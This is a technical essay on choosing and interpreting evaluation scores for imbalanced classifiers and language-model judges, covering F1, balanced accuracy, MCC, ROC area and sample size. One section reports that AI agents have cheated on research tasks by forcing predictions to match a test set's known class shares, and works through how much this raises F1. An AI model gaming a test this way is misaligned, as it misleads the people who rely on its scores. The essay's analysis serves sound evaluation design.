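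The older way to reach a chosen prevalence is to discard items at random. Siblini and colleagues compared this method with their formula on a set of card payments, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. The formula gave almost the same result as the average of 1,000 random samples, but a single sample can be far off. Brabec and colleagues tested an image classifier's ability to find one kind of lizard, which appeared in one image in a thousand. They raised its share to 1% by discarding nine tenths of the images, and repeated this 30 times. Each sample still had about 5,000 images, but the precision at a given recall varied considerably. They therefore advise keeping every item and adjusting the score, even if the class shares in the test set are unrealistic.

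The same calculation can give the classes equal shares. Opitz shows that accuracy reweighted this way is mean recall, so a builder who wants balanced accuracy does not have to discard any items.

The stated prevalence should come from the intended use of the model. Siblini and colleagues found that, on very imbalanced datasets, scores reweighted to a prevalence of 0.5 often ranked models differently from the original scores. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen used a reweighted F1 to match features inside a language model with topic labels, because ordinary F1 is not comparable between common and rare labels. They set the prevalence to 0.001 after trying several values, and reported that their method was particularly sensitive to this choice. Choosing the prevalence this way is acceptable when developing a method, but in a grader it would mean choosing the score after seeing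 the results.

A fourth possibility is to use several test sets with different class shares. If a model judges each item separately, making these sets by randomly removing items from one test set adds nothing to what the formula can calculate. Several sets are useful if they come from real sources with different mixes of cases, or if the model adapts its answers to the whole batch.

| Composition | Suitable for | Main weakness |
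|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | Estimating F1 in use | Few positives unless the set is very large |
| Equal shares | Accuracy, with constant answers worth at most 50% | Binary F1 and precision are too high if positives are rare in use |
| Many items of both classes, reweighted | Estimating F1 in use when positives are rare, or comparing test sets | Assumes unchanged error rates and magnifies chance variation in false alarms |
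| Several sets with different shares | Checking error rates across sources, or testing models that adapt to the batch | Needs more labelled data |

### Equal class shares across splits

Stratification usually means giving every split of the data the same class shares. If a program randomly divides the 1,000 messages into five folds of 200, each fold has 20 unsafe messages on average, but usually anywhere from about 13 to 27. Model D's F1 would then vary between 0.56 and 0.68 even if its error rates stayed constant. With only ten unsafe messages and ten folds, about one fold in three would have none. A stratified split avoids this by dividing each class separately, so that every fold gets exactly 20 unsafe messages in the first case and one in the second.

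Stratifying is harder when items can have several labels, because moving a message that is both a threat and spam changes the share of both. Treating each combination of labels as a class works only if there are few combinations, since otherwise many may occur just once. Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas (2011), in *On the Stratification of Multi-Label Data*, proposed a method that starts with the rarest label. It assigns each item with that label to the fold furthest below its target count for the label, then repeats this with the rarest label among the remaining items. Rare labels go first because an uneven split of them is hard to correct later, while common labels leave enough items to even out the folds.

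### Shortcuts through subgroups

Stratification can also mean balancing the labels within each subgroup of the data. A set can be balanced overall and still allow a model to guess the label from something irrelevant. Suppose 1,000 messages come from two sources:

| Source | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Public forum | 450 | 50 |
| Support desk | 50 | 450 |

A program that ignores the text and labels every forum message "unsafe" and every support message "safe" has 450 true positives, 50 false positives and 50 false negatives. Its F1 is 0.90, compared with 0.797 for model D on a balanced set. If each source had 250 messages of each class, the program's F1 would be 0.50.

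Reporting F1 for each source separately doesn't solve the problem by itself. The program scores 0.947 on the forum, because 90% of the messages there are unsafe, and 0 on the support desk. A reader who saw only the forum score would think the program works well. Mean recall is 0.50 in both sources, which shows that the program can't tell the classes apart in either.

Verma found an extreme case in the news collection, where 52% of the original articles were fake. A classifier that saw only an article's subject heading had an F1 of 1.000, because real articles had one of two headings and fake articles one of six others. Resampling could not balance the labels within a heading, because each heading contained only one class. Removing the headings was not enough, because the real articles all came from one news agency, whose name appeared in 99.2% of them. After Verma also removed the agency's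 name and the duplicate articles, a classifier still had an F1 of 0.981, apparently because it recognised the publishers' house styles. Models trained on this collection did little better than chance at ranking true and false statements in a separate set of fact-checked political statements.

Whether a shortcut is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. If most forum messages are unsafe, a deployed filter can reasonably use the source. But if the grader is meant to measure how well a model understands messages, the source should not predict the label. The same applies to length and difficulty. Anthropic has balanced labels within difficulty levels.

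A test set can rarely be balanced on everything at once. Three sources, three lengths and four levels of difficulty make 36 subgroups, so 100 unsafe messages would average fewer than three per subgroup. A more practical check is to train a simple classifier on only the information that should not matter. *GLUE* describes such a check on a small diagnostic set, where a model has to decide how one sentence relates to another. Two classifiers given only the second sentence were right 32.7% and 36.4% of the time, while always answering "entailment" would be right 42% of the time. The second sentence alone is therefore unlikely to reveal the answer, though more powerful classifiers might find cues that simple ones miss.

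### Matched pairs

Matched pairs control for many subgroups at once. Each pair contains one item of each class, and the two differ only in the detail that decides the label, as in the clinical notes that Zhang and Beheshti used. Source, length and topic are then the same or nearly the same for both items, so they cannot reveal the label.

But if a model can use the fact that exactly one item in each pair is positive, it can compare the two items instead of judging each one separately. For example, if a model's scores for the two classes form bell curves one standard deviation apart, it classifies 69% of single items correctly with the best threshold. If it labels the higher-scoring item in each pair as positive, it is right about 76% of the time, even though it is no better at the task.

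This happened with QNLI, a test in GLUE where a model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The test treats each question-sentence pair as a separate item. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) instead had its model rank the candidate sentences for each question, and reports a significant gain in accuracy. *FreeLB* (2019) reports matching up items with the same question, including those in the test set, so that its model could compare them. The builders of GLUE replaced an early release of QNLI because a flaw let models solve an easier task than intended, probably this kind of comparison.

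To stop the model from comparing the two items of a pair, the grader can present them separately, so that the model has no memory of one when it answers the other. Both items should also be in the same split. In WNLI, another GLUE test, some sentences occur in both the training and the development data with different labels, so a model that memorises the training examples gets the corresponding development items wrong.

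### When participants know the class shares

Knowing that half of all test items are positive can help an agent even when the items don't come in pairs. Li and colleagues, who built HackBench, list ways AI agents cheat on research tasks, and their example of "overfitting" is an agent that forces its predictions to match the test set's known, balanced class distribution. They give one example for each category, so the list doesn't show how common this is.

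The method corrects a bad threshold. Suppose a filter assigns risk scores to 500 unsafe and 500 safe messages, and the scores for each class form a bell curve, with means two standard deviations apart. Its threshold is too high, so it catches only half of the unsafe messages and flags 2.3% of the safe ones, for an F1 of 0.657. An agent that knows the class shares can ignore the threshold and label the 500 highest-scoring messages "unsafe". This raises F1 to 0.841 without improving the risk scores. The rule would be useless in practice. If only 100 of 1,000 messages were unsafe, flagging 500 would limit F1 to 200/600, or 0.333, even with a perfect ranking.

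Researchers have built the same assumption into published methods, apparently without meaning to cheat. In few-shot learning, a model sees only a few labelled examples of each class and then classifies a batch of new items. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2022) points out that the standard tests always used batches with exactly equal class shares. Some of the best methods classified the whole batch together and pushed their predictions towards equal shares, and one of them, PT-MAP, strictly required equal shares. When Veilleux and colleagues drew the class shares at random for each batch, PT-MAP's accuracy fell by 18 to 20 percentage points in tests with five classes. The change did not affect methods that classified each item separately, and some methods that used the whole batch now did worse than these.

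Keeping the class shares secret is the simplest defence, but a grader that returns an ordinary F1 can reveal them. A participant who submits "unsafe" for every message and gets a score of F can calculate the prevalence as F / (2 − F). A score of 0.182, for example, means that 10% of the messages are unsafe. Reweighted F1 prevents this because the same submission gets a score that depends only on the stated prevalence, which is already public. The builder can therefore tell participants which prevalence to prepare for and keep the actual class shares secret until the test is over.

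Drawing new class proportions for each evaluation protects against participants who have learned the old ones. Without reweighting, however, scores can't be compared across evaluations, because the same model's F1 would change with the proportions.

Scoring one item at a time prevents a model from filling a quota or ranking the test items against each other. A developer who knows the class shares can still choose a threshold in advance to suit them. In the example above, a fixed threshold midway between the two bell curves also gives an F1 of about 0.841. Scoring items separately therefore works best when the shares are secret. It also takes more computing time and rules out methods that legitimately learn from a batch, so it makes little sense if the deployed model will process items in batches. In that case, varying the shares is the better test.

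### How many positive items a test set needs

A test set is a sample, so a model's score on it differs by chance from the score it would get on all possible items. For recall, the only sample size that matters is the number of positive items. With 100 unsafe messages, a measured recall of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.09 either way. With 20, the margin is about 0.20, so the true recall could plausibly be as low as 0.50 or as high as 0.90.

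The usual approximation for the number of positives needed is 3.84 × t(1 − t) / h², where h is the margin of error. The table applies it to a recall of t = 0.70. The last two columns show how many items a builder would have to label to find that many positives when they occur at their natural rates.

| Margin of error | Positives needed | Items to label if 10% are positive | Items to label if 1% are positive |
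|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81 | 810 | 8,100 |
| 0.05 | 323 | 3,230 | 32,300 |
| 0.03 | 897 | 8,970 | 89,700 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many positives. For small samples, the Wilson interval, which Baygin and colleagues use, is more accurate than a symmetric margin. If 14 of 20 positives are caught, the Wilson interval for recall runs from 0.48 to 0.85.

F1 has no equally simple formula for its confidence interval, because chance affects both the numerator and the denominator of the score. The usual solution is the bootstrap. A program draws 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 test items, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It calculates F1 on this sample, then repeats both steps a few thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

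For model D, this gives an interval of about 0.56 to 0.71. The interval is wide for a set of 1,000 messages because the 850 true negatives do not count toward F1, so the score depends only on the 150 messages that are unsafe or flagged. With a fifth as many messages of each kind, the interval would be roughly 0.45 to 0.78. By contrast, Verma's classifier had an F1 of 0.991 on 7,766 articles, almost half of them fake, with a bootstrap interval of 0.988 to 0.993.

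When items are related, such as messages from the same conversation or the two halves of a matched pair, the program should resample whole groups of them. Baygin and colleagues show the difference with 700 recordings from ten people, where overall accuracy is 0.857. Treating the recordings as independent gives an interval of 0.829 to 0.881, but resampling the people gives 0.677 to 0.916. Adding more recordings of the same ten people would do little to narrow the second interval.

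The bootstrap can't produce errors that never occurred in the test. If a filter raises no false alarms on 900 safe messages, its precision is 1 in every bootstrap sample that contains a correct detection. But a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.33% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on those messages. If that filter's recall were 0.70 and one message in 1,000 were unsafe, its precision would be 0.17.

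The number of negative items therefore matters too, especially when a grader reweights the score to a low prevalence. The cautious filter's nine false alarms in 900 are consistent with a false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 1.9%. If its recall is exactly 0.50, its F1 across that range is between 0.60 and 0.65 at a prevalence of 0.1, but between 0.30 and 0.49 at 0.01.

Brabec and colleagues prove a bound that helps divide effort between the two classes. At any prevalence, the range of plausible values for precision is no wider than the larger of the relative errors of recall and the false-alarm rate, where relative error is the margin of error divided by the rate itself. For model D, these are about 13% and 27%, so the range is at most 0.27 wide. Adding unsafe messages would not lower this limit, but doubling the number of safe ones would reduce it to about 0.19. If both margins are at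 the 95% level, the bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

When a grader averages scores over many classes, each class needs enough items. Jørgensen and Hansen ignored labels with fewer than 50 occurrences to reduce chance variation. A grader that did the same would not measure performance on the rarest classes, so its builder would have to collect more examples of any of those classes that matter.

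The right number of items depends on the decision the score has to support. If the pass mark is an F1 of 0.60, model D's score of 0.636 passes, but its interval includes values well below the mark. Raising the lower end of the interval to 0.60 would take about 4,200 messages, 420 of them unsafe. Choosing between model D and the cautious filter, whose F1 scores differ by 0.007, would take far more. For such comparisons, the program should calculate both models' scores on the same bootstrap samples and compute the interval for the difference, because the effects of items that are easy or hard for both models then largely cancel out.

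## Choosing scores to use beside or instead of F1

F1 ignores true negatives, changes with prevalence and requires a yes-or-no answer for every item. Each score in the table avoids at least one of these limits. Specificity is the share of safe messages that a filter passes, which is 850/900, or 0.944, for model D. For the scores that require probabilities, model N gives every message a 0.1 probability of being unsafe. Model D gives 0.583 to the messages it flags and 0.034 to the rest, which are the true shares of unsafe messages in the two groups.

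| Score | Formula | Model N | Model D | Best uninformed score | Changes with prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.500 | 0.822 | 0.5 | No |
| Youden's J | recall + specificity − 1 | 0 | 0.644 | 0 | No |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | Undefined, usually set to 0 | 0.595 | 0 | Yes |
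| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0 | 0.592 | 0 | Yes |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random unsafe message gets a higher probability than a random safe one, with ties counting half | 0.500 | 0.822 | 0.5 | No |
| Average precision | Sum over thresholds of precision × gain in recall | 0.100 | 0.438 | About p | Yes |
| Recall at a false-alarm rate of at most 6% | TP / (TP + FN) at that threshold | 0 | 0.700 | 0.06 | No |
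| Log loss (lower is better) | Mean of −ln(probability given to the true class) | 0.325 | 0.212 | 0.325 | Yes |
| Cost per 1,000 messages, if a miss costs 20 false alarms (lower is better) | 20FN + FP | 2,000 | 650 | 900 | Yes |

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy is another name for mean recall, and Youden's J is the same measure on a scale where guessing scores 0. A program that flags a random share q of all messages has a recall of q and a specificity of 1 − q, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any q. This means the builder doesn't have to work out a new baseline for each test set. Opitz lists five properties that one might want in a score that treats classes equally, including a known limit on guessers' scores and independence from prevalence. Mean recall has all five, but averaged F1 depends on prevalence.

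Balanced accuracy can be high even when most flags are wrong. If 1% of messages are unsafe, a filter with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 has a balanced accuracy of 0.925, but more than nine in ten of the messages it flags are safe.

Optimising for balanced accuracy makes this worse. With P unsafe and M safe messages, flagging a message that has probability s of being unsafe adds s/(2P) to the score on average and subtracts (1 − s)/(2M). The gain exceeds the loss whenever s is greater than the prevalence p, so a model scores best by flagging every message that is more likely than average to be unsafe. At a prevalence of 1%, that includes messages with a 2% chance of being unsafe. Balanced accuracy weights a miss (1 − p)/p times as heavily as a false alarm, or 99 times at this prevalence, whether or not that matches the real harm.

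The builder can also inflate balanced accuracy by adding easy negatives. Suppose a filter catches 90 of 100 unsafe messages but also flags 450 of 900 safe ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.70. If the builder adds 9,000 blank messages, which any filter lets through, the false-alarm rate drops from 50% to 4.5% and balanced accuracy rises to 0.927. F1 stays at 0.281. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence when the error rates are fixed, but the blank messages lower the false-alarm rate.

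### The Matthews correlation coefficient and its critics

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the true and predicted labels when both are coded as 0 and 1. It runs from −1 to 1. If every item gets the same predicted label, the formula becomes 0/0, and scikit-learn returns 0.

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) argues that accuracy and F1 can be far too optimistic on imbalanced data, whereas MCC is high only if the classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Swapping the positive and negative classes also leaves MCC unchanged. In an example by Baygin and colleagues with 50 items in one class and 950 in the other, F1 is 0.727 or 0.984, depending on which class is positive, but MCC is 0.715 either way. If a grader uses MCC, it therefore doesn't matter whether "safe" is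 the positive class. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, also calls MCC more informative and truthful than accuracy or F1.

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, extend the case to balanced accuracy and J. They show that, if q is the share of items that the classifier flags,

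MCC = J × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

For model D, the MCC is 0.644 × √(0.09/0.1056), or 0.595. The square root lowers the score of a filter that flags far more items than are positive. In one of their cases, a classifier has a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95 on very imbalanced data. If one item in 1,000 is positive, a classifier with these rates has a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but only about 2% of its flags are correct and its MCC is 0.14.

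The critics object that MCC depends on the test set as well as the classifier. The table compares model D with the cautious filter, which has a recall of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. Each filter's error rates are the same in every row.

| Share unsafe | Balanced accuracy, D | Balanced accuracy, cautious | MCC, D | MCC, cautious | Kappa, D | Kappa, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.822 | 0.745 | 0.665 | 0.562 | 0.644 | 0.490 |
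| 0.1 | 0.822 | 0.745 | 0.595 | 0.624 | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| 0.01 | 0.822 | 0.745 | 0.266 | 0.402 | 0.180 | 0.394 |

MCC can fall even when a model's recall and specificity both rise. *Mind your prevalence!* describes a model with a recall of 0.68, a specificity of 0.85 and an MCC of 0.520 on 2,000 items, 60% of them positive. When the test leaves out the half of the items that the model was not designed for, recall rises to 0.71 and specificity to 0.89, but MCC drops to 0.377 because 90% of the remaining items are positive. The paper proposes calculating MCC as if the classes were equal in size, in which case it rises from about 0.54 to 0.61.

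Li objects more fundamentally that precision describes the results of using a model on a particular population, not the model itself, so a good model can have low precision. Li also calls MCC overly conservative, citing an example where three of ten predictions are wrong and MCC is only 0.36. This argument is weak because MCC is a correlation, which is on a different scale from the share of correct predictions. Li is also mistaken in saying that the order of right and wrong predictions affects MCC, because the formula uses only the four confusion-matrix counts.

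Chicco and colleagues accept that MCC depends on prevalence, and they write that when a test set's prevalence is arbitrary, as in many medical studies, it may be best to ignore scores that depend on it. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. If the test set has the same class shares as the data the deployed system will receive, the score should reflect how many flags will be wrong, and MCC does. If the shares are arbitrary because of how the data was collected, balanced accuracy is safer, or the builder can reweight the counts before calculating MCC.

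A filter can also easily raise its MCC by flagging only a few cases it is sure of. One that flags only the ten most obvious unsafe messages, all correctly, misses 90% of what it should find. Its balanced accuracy is 0.55 and its F1 is 0.18, but its MCC is 0.30, so it would meet a seemingly modest pass mark of 0.30.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares a model's accuracy with that of a random guesser who flags the same share of items. Model D flags 12% of the messages. A guesser with that rate would be right 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.88 = 80.4% of the time, so model D's kappa is (0.920 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.592. Kappa is usually close to MCC and depends on prevalence in the same way. Baygin and colleagues construct two tables, each with 85 of 100 labels in agreement. Kappa is 0.700 when the classes are about equal in size and 0.318 when one of them is much larger.

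In grading, kappa is best used as psychologists use it, to measure how well two raters agree when neither is the standard of truth. For example, a developer can compare the kappa between a program and a physician with the kappa between two physicians on the same items. Comparing kappas from test sets with different class proportions is as misleading as comparing F1 scores from those sets.

### When the labels are wrong

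Balanced accuracy is independent of prevalence only if the test labels are correct. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, notes that expert labelers disagree on up to 25% of cases in some medical research. His simulations show that with imperfect labels, all the common scores change with prevalence, including recall, J and MCC.

Suppose 5% of the labels in each class are wrong at random. Model D's true balanced accuracy is 0.822 however common unsafe messages are, but its measured value is 0.790 if half of the messages are unsafe, 0.717 if 10% are and 0.552 if 1% are. At 1%, five out of six messages labelled "unsafe" are safe messages with wrong labels, and Model D is marked wrong when it correctly passes them. Checking the labels of the rare class by hand may therefore improve a grader more than choosing a better formula.

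Foody also finds that a classifier no better than a coin toss can get a fairly high MCC. Random guesses can't correlate with labels whose errors are independent of them, so this can happen only if the classifier and the labels tend to be wrong on the same items. This is a risk when one language model has labelled the test set and a similar model is being evaluated on it.

### The areas under two curves

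A filter that gives each message a probability can be tested at every threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under the ROC curve, or ROC area, equals the chance that a random positive item ranks above a random negative one. Average precision is the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve.

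Many researchers hold that precision-recall curves suit imbalanced data better than ROC curves do. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, gives the standard argument that the many negative items can dominate the ROC area, so a large improvement in finding the rare class hardly changes it. Baygin and colleagues demonstrate the difference by scoring 100 positive and 100 negative items, then repeating each negative item 99 times. The ROC area is 0.866 in both sets, but average precision drops from 0.884 to 0.354 because most of the flagged items would now be false alarms.

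McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. If t is the score of a randomly chosen positive item, the two areas are

ROC area = 1 − mean of [false-alarm rate at t]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × mean of [false-alarm rate at t / share of all items flagged at t]

The only differences are the constant 1 − p, which is the same for every model on a test set, and the division by the share of items flagged. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there count much more.

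For example, suppose a filter ranks the 1,000 messages by risk and puts a safe message directly above an unsafe one. Swapping the two raises the ROC area by 1/90,000 wherever they are in the list. If they are in first and second place, the swap raises average precision by 0.005. If they are in places 500 and 501 and the unsafe message is the 95th in the list, it raises average precision by only 0.000004. The better score therefore depends on where in the list mistakes matter most, which class imbalance doesn't determine. A drug company that can test only the most promising molecules should care about the top of the list. In cancer screening, the most serious mistake is to rank a patient with cancer so low that the test misses them, and McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area for that use.

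They also prove that, under certain conditions, the correction that raises the precision-recall area most will fall within the group with the higher share of positives. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, they repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Choosing by ROC area improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by precision-recall area improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets, results were mixed when the groups had similar shares of positives, but the effect was larger when the shares differed more.

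The belief they criticise has spread with little support. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

Li's simulations also support the ROC area, which varied least of all the scores when prevalence changed, both in its values for single models and in its ranking of several. This evidence is not decisive, because a comparison based on constancy under changing prevalence will favour scores that don't depend on prevalence. Li's further analysis suggests that covering all thresholds instead of one also helps keep the score stable. Neither finding shows that choosing a model by ROC area gives the most useful one at a given prevalence.

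Small test sets make the ROC area unreliable. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored random predictions 100 times at each of many class ratios. The ROC area always averaged about 0.5, but under extreme imbalance a lucky run typically reached about 0.75. F1 and MCC usually stayed within 0.05 of their averages. The cause is probably the number of positive items rather than their share. With a single positive item, the ROC area of random scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the luckier half of the runs averages 0.75. With 100 positive and 900 negative items, the standard deviation of the ROC area is only 0.03.

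Both areas ignore the threshold, so a filter can score well and still flag nothing in use. Average precision also depends on the program that calculates it. When Baygin and colleagues rounded the scores in their imbalanced set to seven distinct values, average precision was 0.230, but joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines gave 0.412. A participant who knew that a grader drew straight lines could get a higher result by rounding their scores.

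### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

Often a team can handle only a limited number of false alarms. The grader can then set a limit on the false-alarm rate and measure recall at that limit. With a limit of 6%, model D scores 0.70. With a limit of 1%, model D exceeds the limit as it stands, and the cautious filter scores 0.50. Flagging at random scores only 0.06 or 0.01, the same as the limit.

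Recall under a false-alarm limit is hard to game by guessing but sensitive to how the grader sets the threshold. A limit of 1% on 900 safe messages allows nine false alarms, and a threshold chosen on the test set will be fitted to those nine messages. The grader should set the threshold on separate data and report the false-alarm rate on the test set. Easy negatives inflate this score too, because adding them lets the system raise more false alarms on the difficult ones and stay within the limit. The limit also does not determine precision in use, which still depends on prevalence.

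### Log loss

When someone else will act on a filter's probabilities, those probabilities have to be accurate. Baygin and colleagues built three versions of a classifier that ranked 5,000 items identically and had the same ROC area (0.825) and accuracy (0.769). Log loss was 0.477 for the version with accurate probabilities, 0.519 for the one that was too cautious and 0.547 for the one that was too confident.

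Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimates. But a model that can't distinguish the classes can still get a low log loss when positives are rare. If it reports the prevalence for every case, its log loss is 0.693 at a prevalence of 0.5, 0.325 at 0.1 and 0.056 at 0.01. A reader who saw only the last figure might think the model was nearly perfect.

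A single confident mistake can also ruin the score. If model N reported a probability of 0 instead of 0.1, its log loss would be infinite. Many programs prevent this by replacing 0 with a tiny number. Model N would score 3.45 with 10⁻¹⁵ and 1.61 with 10⁻⁷, so the specification has to state which number to use.

### Expected cost

If the builder knows how harmful each kind of error is, the grader can add up the harm. In the first table a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, so model D's total harm is 20 × 30 + 50 = 650, and the total for flagging everything is 900. If a miss is r times as harmful as a false alarm, model D's total is 30r + 50. That is less than the total for always answering "safe" if r is above 0.7, and less than the total for flagging everything if r is below 28.3. Outside this range a constant answer scores best, as it should, because a filter with model D's error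 rates would be of no use at those ratios.

Expected cost also leads to more sensible thresholds than F1. With calibrated probabilities, a model should flag any message whose probability of being unsafe is above 1/(1 + r), or 0.048 for r = 20. This threshold is the same for good and bad models, whereas the best threshold for F1 falls as a model gets worse.

Baygin and colleagues measured the difference on 2,000 constructed test items, 10% of them positive, with r = 20. They chose each threshold on separate validation data. Of the five thresholds they tried, the one with the highest F1 scored 0.738 on the test items but had the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 items. The threshold chosen for low cost had an F1 of 0.591 and a cost of 279.5 per 1,000 items.

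Because the cost is a sum over items, a training program can use it to reward each answer separately, which is impossible with F1 or MCC. Its weakness is that people often don't know the ratio, and anyone who can change the ratio after seeing the results can choose the winner. For example, Model D beats the cautious filter at any ratio above 2.05 and loses to it at any lower ratio.

### Selecting language-model judges

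Language models now do much of the grading of other models, for example by deciding whether a response breaks a safety rule. The developer first has to choose such a judge, usually by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should use balanced accuracy for this. If a model breaks the rule in a share x of its responses, the judge will report a share

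y = recall × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

The difference between two models' reported violation rates is J times the difference between their true rates. If model D judged two models with true violation rates of 5% and 10%, the reported rates would be 8.8% and 12.0%, shrinking the gap from 5 points to 3.2. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the gap, and ranking judges by balanced accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by J.

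Collot and colleagues give two cases from their own work at Meta. Each uses 1,000 labelled responses.

| Case | Judge | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Averaged F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% positive | A | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 8.3% positive | B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 20% positive | A | 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 20% positive | B | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

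They regard judge A as the right choice in both cases. Judge B scores higher on F1 and averaged F1 in the first case, and on accuracy in both.

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which then ranked five models. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking the models in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 70.7% for averaged F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges had recalls and false-alarm rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, so half of them were worse than guessing. Real candidates are more alike, and the gaps between these percentages might be smaller or larger for them.

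The argument from J ignores noise in the reported shares. A judge that flags more responses also produces a more variable count, which can cancel the advantage of a higher J. In the second case, suppose each judge rates 2,000 responses from a model with a 20% violation rate and 2,000 from a model with a 25% rate. Judge A will rank the models correctly about 91% of the time and judge B about 94%, even though judge A has the higher balanced accuracy. When the difference between models is small, how reliably a judge ranks them depends on J divided by the standard deviation of a single verdict, √(y(1 − y)). At a given prevalence, this ratio is proportional to MCC, which is 0.35 for judge A and 0.41 for judge B. In the first case, the two judges have almost the same MCC, 0.427 and 0.423. The simulation did not include MCC, so it can't show whether MCC or balanced accuracy is better for choosing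 a judge.

Common practice is to validate graders by averaged F1 instead. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, has a language model decide whether a response meets criteria written with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that OpenAI validated its grader, GPT-4.1, by averaged F1. The grader scored 0.709 against physicians' verdicts, about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. The physicians judged 77.0% of the criteria to be met, so a grader that always answered "met" would have an accuracy of 0.77 but an averaged F1 of only 0.435. This is a good reason to prefer averaged F1 to accuracy, and *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that follows the same method, gives a similar one. Balanced accuracy would also give the constant answer a low score, 0.5, so this is not a reason to prefer averaged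 F1 to balanced accuracy.

Other medical benchmarks have kept averaged F1 and added a human comparison:

- *MeditronFO* (2026) tested another grader on HealthBench's physician verdicts. It scored 0.698, against 0.672 for the physicians themselves.
- *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports an averaged F1 of 0.930 and a kappa of 0.861 for its grader. The three physicians averaged 0.904 and 0.810.
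- *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, found that two physicians had an averaged F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.512 with each other.

These scores are easier to interpret beside the human figure. A grader with an averaged F1 of 0.75 would be at the human level on the Japanese criteria but far below it on the evidence-traceable ones. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases, and with labels that uncertain, balanced accuracy is no longer independent of prevalence, which weakens the case for using it here.

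Averaged F1 has one advantage in that it tends to favour judges that flag about as many items as are positive. In Meta's first case, the true violation rate is 8.3%. Judge A would report 19.6% and judge B 11.6%, so judge B is less misleading if a company publishes the rate itself. *MeditronFO* shows how much the choice of grader can affect published figures. On one part of HealthBench, its grader scored the same model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's grader had, but on two other parts it gave higher scores. The researchers therefore compare models only under a single grader.

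Collot and colleagues note that using any of these scores means assuming that the judge makes the same errors on every model. If a judge is more lenient towards models related to it, no score calculated on pooled labels will reveal the bias, so the developer should compare the judge's error rates for each model separately.

### When F1 is still the best choice

All the scores based on specificity need a meaningful number of true negatives, and some tasks don't have one. Suppose a program has to find the 20 names in a 1,000-word article. Every other stretch of text counts as a negative, which gives 4,970 negatives if a name can have up to five words, or 9,935 if the limit is ten. A program that finds 15 of the names and reports ten wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of about 0.87 with either limit. If it reported 100 wrong names instead, most of its output would be wrong and its F1 would drop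 from 0.667 to 0.222, but its balanced accuracy would still be about 0.865 with the five-word limit.

Search has the same structure. Adding easy negatives also leaves F1 unchanged, while it inflates balanced accuracy and the ROC area. MCC adds little in these tasks because, as the number of true negatives grows, it approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall, which is close to F1 unless precision and recall are far apart. In Baygin and colleagues' example, increasing the number of true negatives from ten to 10,000 raises MCC from 0.400 to 0.899, while F1 stays at 0.900.

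F1 is therefore a sound main score if the task is to find members of one class, the size of the other class is arbitrary, and missed items and false alarms both matter but their relative importance is unknown. If their relative importance is known, F-beta or expected cost is better. If the negatives are real cases that matter, such as healthy patients, the grader needs a score that counts them.

### Matching the score to the purpose

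| Purpose of the grader | Main score | Companion score |
|---|---|---|
| Find items of one class when negatives are countless, as in search and extraction | Binary F1 | Precision and recall |
| Compare filters on test sets with different class shares | Balanced accuracy | Precision at the prevalence expected in use |
| Summarise performance on both classes when the test set has the class shares expected in use | MCC | Recall and specificity |
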